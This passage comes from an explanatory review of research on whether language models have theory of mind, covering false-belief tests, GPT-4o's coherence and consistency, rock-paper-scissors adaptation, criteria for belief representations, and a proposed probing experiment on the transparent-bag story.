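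When asked who had put the wine in the garage, the model also consistently favoured Marta, although David had put it there. It did so even when the researchers reworded the questions to make them nearly identical. David's belief depends on his having put the wine there and missed the move, so the model can apparently pick the right location for him without keeping track of what he did. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities instead of a single ability to reason about minds.

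## What the internal evidence does to claims of machine theory of mind

Kosinski suggested in 2023 that language models might have a theory of mind, using only their answers to false-belief tests as evidence. He left readers with two options. Either the tests are valid and a model that passes them has theory of mind, or a model can pass without it and the tests are flawed, in which case psychologists may have to discard them. According to Ullman, Kosinski chose the first option.

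Ullman replied that GPT-3.5 had not really passed, since small changes to the stories made it fail. He thought a later model might well pass both the classic stories and his variations, but that one could still doubt that it had a theory of mind while trusting the tests for children, because people don't judge minds by behaviour alone. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day" and means it, but nobody thinks it rude to ignore a recording of those words triggered by a detector. A right answer that is good evidence about a child can also be poor evidence about a model because children learn from far less language, and there is reason to think they are built differently.

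Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, later added the example of a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which children show that they recognise their reflection by touching a mark on their forehead. Nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

If the algorithm behind an answer matters, then evidence from inside the model matters both to sceptics and to people who credit models with theory of mind. Such evidence can discredit a right answer by showing that the model used an unsuitable algorithm, but it might also excuse a wrong answer if the algorithm turns out to be suitable.

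### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues divide the statement that a model "has" theory of mind into three claims, each stronger than the last:

- The model attributes the same mental states as people do when it gets the same information.
- It arrives at them by the same computation.
- That computation is a theory, meaning a general model of how mental states cause actions, which the reasoner runs backwards to infer the mental states behind an action.

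Most of the favourable evidence, including Kosinski's, is about the first claim, while Ullman changed the stories to test the second, so they can both be right about the same model. Hu and colleagues think researchers should focus on computations, because nobody can list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible.

Models can reach similar scores through different processes. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes training models by reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind tests. A model with 7 billion parameters learned to write readable reasoning that tracked the characters' beliefs. Models with 3 billion or fewer also became accurate, but their written reasoning became shorter and lost much of its meaning.

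Comparing a model's computation with a person's is harder, because psychologists don't agree on how people work out what others are thinking. Some think people apply a theory, others think they imagine themselves in the other person's position, and others think they read mental states directly from visible cues. It is unclear whether Prakash and colleagues' lookbacks resemble any of these.

Hu and colleagues also warn that looking inside language models is "not a cure-all", because researchers still have to decide what to look for. They suggest starting from psychologists' models, in which beliefs, desires and goals together produce actions. The internal studies have covered only a small part of this, mostly beliefs. Steele and colleagues say their stories don't test whether a language model can predict an action from a belief.

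### Apples, oranges and a film festival

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o (May 2024 version) had a theory of mind in the sense of a causal model of minds and behaviour, even one unlike ours. They did this without examining its internals. Such a causal model should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically; abstract, working the same way in situations that differ only on the surface; and consistent, so that its inferences from actions agree with its predictions of actions.

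Muchovej and colleagues tested coherence with a story in which a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each contains apples, oranges or both. They told GPT-4o what Jason believes is in each container, which fruits he likes and what is really there, then asked which one he will open. There are 243 combinations. They compared GPT-4o's predictions with a set of rules for how a sensible person would act, and with simpler rules that left out beliefs, desires or the effort of walking.

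GPT-4o's answers agreed best with the full rules, so it did well on coherence, and Muchovej and colleagues accept that it may have a coherent theory of mind. But the test was easy, because Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but a fruit he dislikes, which makes "box" the right answer 85% of the time. GPT-4o also got some of the crossings right, so it was not just answering "box" every time.

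A version of the problem set at a film festival tests whether the model's theory is abstract. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Both last two hours, and each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. Every prompt about fruit has a counterpart about films, so a model with an abstract theory should give matching answers to both. The table shows how strongly GPT-4o's answers in the two settings correlated.

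| GPT-4o's task | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the action | 0.48 | 0.41–0.56 |
| Infer the beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68–0.85 |
| Infer beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20–0.57 |
| Infer the desires | 0.18 | 0.09–0.27 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacks an abstract theory, although they allow that its belief inferences may be partly abstract.

But the two settings aren't quite equivalent. If Jason dislikes oranges, a box with both fruits still suits him because he can take an apple. If he dislikes romance, he can't watch only the action half of an action-romance, so he might reasonably wait for a pure action film. Under the rules carried over from the fruit version, he would instead choose the earlier action-romance.

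In the fruit version, the rules choose the costly option in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. Suppose someone at the festival waits only when the later film is purely the genre he likes and the earlier one isn't. He also waits in four combinations, but only two of them match the four in the fruit version. The correlation between the two sets of choices is about 0.41, slightly lower than GPT-4o's 0.48. Unless the prompts exclude this behaviour, the low correlation for actions is weak evidence that GPT-4o lacks abstraction. The experiment had no human participants, whose answers might have revealed the problem.

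The consistency test avoids this difficulty because it compares GPT-4o's answers within each setting. Bayes' rule states how predictions and inferences should fit together:

$$P(\text{belief} \mid \text{action, desire}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief, desire}) \times P(\text{belief})$$

Suppose Jason likes only apples, and GPT-4o predicts that he will cross the room only if he thinks the box contains just oranges. If GPT-4o is then told that he crossed the room, it should infer that he thinks the box contains just oranges. Muchovej and colleagues compared the inferences implied by GPT-4o's predictions with those it gave when asked directly. They also tried a more lenient test, in which GPT-4o only had to predict Jason's action when given the belief or desire it had inferred from that action.

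GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues call its predictions and inferences "unrelated", which is a stronger claim than that they match imperfectly. People's might match imperfectly too, since the participants in Gandhi and colleagues' study often erred when they had to work back from Noor's actions to her beliefs. The GPT-4o result is still the best evidence in Muchovej and colleagues' paper against a single causal model that works in both directions. It comes from one language model, now more than two years old, though the researchers expect others to be similar.

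### Predicting an opponent without beating him

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object to nearly all theory-of-mind benchmarks for a different reason. The benchmarks measure what Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone else will do. We assume that a person who can predict someone's behaviour will use the prediction when she acts. They argue that we can't assume this of a language model, so researchers should test functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a partner's behaviour.

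Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. They measure regret, the difference between the best possible score and the model's actual score. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play averages a regret of 1 per round. For comparison, they include a simple program that learns from a table of past moves.

| Player | Correct predictions of the opponent's move | Regret per round |
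|---|---|---|
| Table-based program | 97.4% | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral | 96.7% | 0.54 |
| Reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 | 63.7% | 0.07 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but played no better than chance. The reasoning model played almost perfectly, even though its predictions were poor when it was asked for them. But its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that reacted to its moves.

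The experiment shows that a prediction need not guide behaviour, but it isn't a very good test of theory of mind. A language model can predict "rock" after a long row of "rock" by continuing the pattern, without considering the other player. Its failure to win may not come from mispredicting the opponent either. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B each of the opponent's moves in advance, it still had a regret of 0.24, three times that of the table-based program, because it had difficulty choosing the winning reply.

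Similar gaps appear in more realistic tasks. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in a simulated environment, reports that several models did much better on questions about other agents' minds than on tasks that required using this knowledge. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example from an earlier benchmark, in which Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the cashier. Models correctly say she doesn't know about the mould, but often predict she will report it.

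Riemer and colleagues disagree with Hu and colleagues about what evidence from inside a model can establish. They define theory of mind by the problem it solves, so a system that adapts well to others has it, whether or not it contains an explicit model of their minds. On that definition, finding Noor's belief in a model's activations may help explain the model's behaviour, but it can't show that a model has theory of mind if it adapts poorly.

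### Three ways to read the internal findings

No author cited here fully defends the most generous interpretation, that models track beliefs better than their answers suggest. *Agentic Large Language Models* comes closest. It interprets Zhu and colleagues' probes as evidence that a model keeps the character's perspective separate from the reader's, but it also calls models' performance brittle. De Haan and colleagues also attribute some errors to a lack of robustness rather than a lack of ability, but they base this on models' answers and written reasoning.

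Psychologists already accept that young children who fail the standard tests may have some theory of mind. Hu and colleagues point out that tasks with fewer other demands have revealed it in such children. Some failures in language models are comparable. Mistral wrote out what Kofi the fisherman believed but put the wrong letter in front of it. Without its belief router, OLMo also answered wrongly about Anna, although the slot still held her colour. But the experimenters caused that fault, and nobody has shown that ordinary errors arise in this way.

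A sceptic can argue that finding belief representations inside a model does not offset its failures on perturbed tests. No author cited here states this view in full, but several supply parts of it. A probe may rely on cues in the wording or on information that the model never uses, and Bortoletto and colleagues found that decoded beliefs are themselves fragile. Riemer and colleagues' definition also supports the sceptic, because it excludes beliefs that never affect what the model does.

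These objections are strong against probes and weaker against interventions. Changing a mere correlate of belief would not have made Llama answer "beer", which was not the answer to either of Prakash and colleagues' stories. Removing the routers also showed that models use them in ordinary runs. The sceptic's remaining objection is that these results are narrow, because the models could already solve the stories and the text stated either the belief or who could see whom.

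On the remaining interpretation, models have a real mechanism that answers questions about beliefs but was not made for reasoning about minds. Steele and colleagues come closest to this with their value slot and routers, but their claim is only about what causes the model's answers. They take no position on whether the mechanism involves belief in any richer sense. Sahin reached a similar conclusion from photographs. A preliminary result in Steele and colleagues' appendix also fits this interpretation, since the model handled questions about what Anna thinks Ben thinks by reusing the slot for ordinary beliefs with a separate router.

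A mechanism that also tracks what a painting shows or what a cup looked like yesterday could still be part of theory of mind, since people presumably use the same memory for what a friend believes and what a photograph shows. Beliefs and pictures change differently. Anna's belief about a cup changes if she watches someone repaint it or hears about it, while a painting of the cup stays the same. If models have anything specific to minds, it is more likely to be in the steps that work out a belief than in the slot that holds it. There is least evidence about those steps when a belief depends on more than what the story says a character can see.

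### When does a representation count as a belief?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling an internal state a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria concern a model's own beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France. The last column adapts them to beliefs that a model attributes to someone else, which Herrmann and Levinstein don't discuss.

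| Criterion | The model's own beliefs | Beliefs attributed to Noor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly true, on questions the model should be able to answer | What Noor would believe given what she knows, even if it is false |
| Coherence | Consistent under negation, combination and rephrasing | Consistent for Noor, but free to conflict with the facts and with other characters' beliefs |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works for every subject | It also works for every character and every way of learning something |
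| Use | The model relies on them in producing its output | They affect answers about Noor and her actions, but not answers about the pitcher |

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief representation, accuracy changes the most when the belief belongs to a character in a story. They considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable instead of true, but rejected the idea because reasonableness is harder to test. Noor's belief has to be judged that way, because the correct answer is whatever she could reasonably conclude. What a character could reasonably conclude is easy to determine when Noor misses a swap, but much harder when Sam can't read the label on the bag.

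Herrmann and Levinstein ask for accuracy because true beliefs should help to explain why a model succeeds. Zhu and colleagues' best probes were right a little under 80% of the time, but Mistral failed most of the false-belief questions, so a correct representation of the character's belief explains little of how it answered them.

Herrmann and Levinstein warn that a probe for truth may instead pick up "believed by most Westerners", because the two agree on most test statements. In a study of attributed belief, researchers want a representation of what other people think, and the probe may pick up plain truth instead. False-belief stories can expose that mistake. Ruling out other properties, such as "the earlier state of the pitcher", requires stories in which Noor watches the swap, so that her belief no longer matches the earlier state.

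Coherence is hard to achieve even for ordinary facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes that detected true statements with over 80% accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even after some training on other negated sentences. A similar test for Noor would include "The pitcher does not contain oat milk". The losses that Bortoletto and colleagues found after rewording the prompt are already evidence against coherence.

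Coherence also has to be looser in one respect for attributed beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein want a model to give the same verdict on two sentences that describe the same state of affairs. But Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, so a probe that gave the same verdict on both would get her beliefs wrong.

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. In studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues, the relevant directions differed between collections of stories. However, Herrmann and Levinstein would accept directions that vary if a theory predicted where to look for them. The lookback account partly meets this condition. It predicts which word should hold which kind of information, but not the directions.

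The evidence that a model uses its belief representations comes from interventions. It is fairly good for Steele and colleagues' routers, because removing them ruined answers about belief. Intervening on the directions for belief also had little effect on answers about reality, as the adapted criterion requires. But those experiments don't show that the model uses what Zhu and colleagues decoded from other stories, or that it uses the belief to predict what Anna will do.

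### Finding the fault in the transparent-bag story

The three interpretations lead to different expectations about Ullman's best-known example, in which Sam finds a clear plastic bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and GPT-3.5 predicts that she believes it contains chocolate. The error could have any of four causes. The model may not work out that Sam sees popcorn. It may work this out but not store it where it can retrieve it when processing later words. It may store it but still select "chocolate" from the label. Or it may select "popcorn" and still give the wrong answer, as Mistral did when it wrote the wrong letter.

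Distinguishing these cases requires changing the story. Sam correctly believes the bag contains popcorn, so a probe that detected only the bag's contents would also indicate popcorn. Removing the belief router might also correct the answer, but that answer could then reflect only what is in the bag.

A third food would solve this. Suppose Sam sees popcorn in the clear bag, reads the label "chocolate" and leaves, and Mark then replaces the popcorn with pretzels. Sam should still believe the bag holds popcorn, so her belief, the contents and the label would all differ. In a matched story, the bag would be opaque and Sam would open it and look inside. The model should pass the matched story first, to show that Mark's swap isn't what causes any failure with the clear bag. As with Jake's see-through box, the experimenter would train the probe only on ordinary stories.

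| Where the fault lies | What a probe for Sam's belief should show | What should correct the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the belief | No sign of "popcorn" as her belief anywhere | Copying activations from the point in the matched story where she looks into the bag |
| Storing it | "Popcorn" just after she looks, but not at the later words that should hold it | Copying activations from those later words in the matched story |
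| Selecting it | "Popcorn" where the model stores her belief, but another food at the end of the question | Copying only the router directions from a question that the model answers correctly |
| Reporting it | "Popcorn" at the end of the question as well | Changing the answer format, or the activations in the last layers |

Neither probing nor intervention is enough alone. A probe may find nothing because it was applied to the wrong word or along the wrong direction, and an intervention may correct the answer only by inserting "popcorn" into the model. To check for this, the experimenter could copy the activations from a story about nuts instead. If those activations act as a router, the model should still answer "popcorn", because they should carry the instruction to report Sam's belief and not the contents of the bag in the nut story.

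No study seems to have run both probes and interventions on the transparent-bag story. Outsiders can't run them on GPT-3.5, because OpenAI hasn't released its weights. Mixtral would be a good model to test, since it got nearly all of Nickel and colleagues' questions about transparent containers wrong. So would Llama 3 70B, because Prakash and colleagues have already traced its lookbacks.

The existing evidence suggests that the errors arise when models work out what a character believes. That would fit Keller and Eisenmann's point about gaps in models' knowledge of the world. It would also fit the SCALPEL results, in which GPT-4 usually failed until the story made explicit that the character recognised the contents.

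GPT-3.5's own answers suggest that selection may have gone wrong as well. It favoured "chocolate" far more strongly after the sentence with "believes" than after the one about what Sam loves eating. The story before those sentences was the same, so the difference must have arisen after it. Perhaps "believes" made the model choose whichever food was not in the bag, which could happen even if it had worked out what Sam saw. But "popcorn" in the other sentence doesn't show that it had, because that answer may have come directly from the story's description of what was in the bag.

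If the probe found "popcorn" and a change to the router corrected the answer, that would give supporters of the generous interpretation the example of an ordinary error that they still lack. If the probe found nothing, but the model answered correctly once it received the activations for "Sam sees popcorn", that would favour a general mechanism that works when something else supplies the belief. The sceptic would expect either result to disappear when the experimenter reworded the story, so the experiment would need several wordings from the start.
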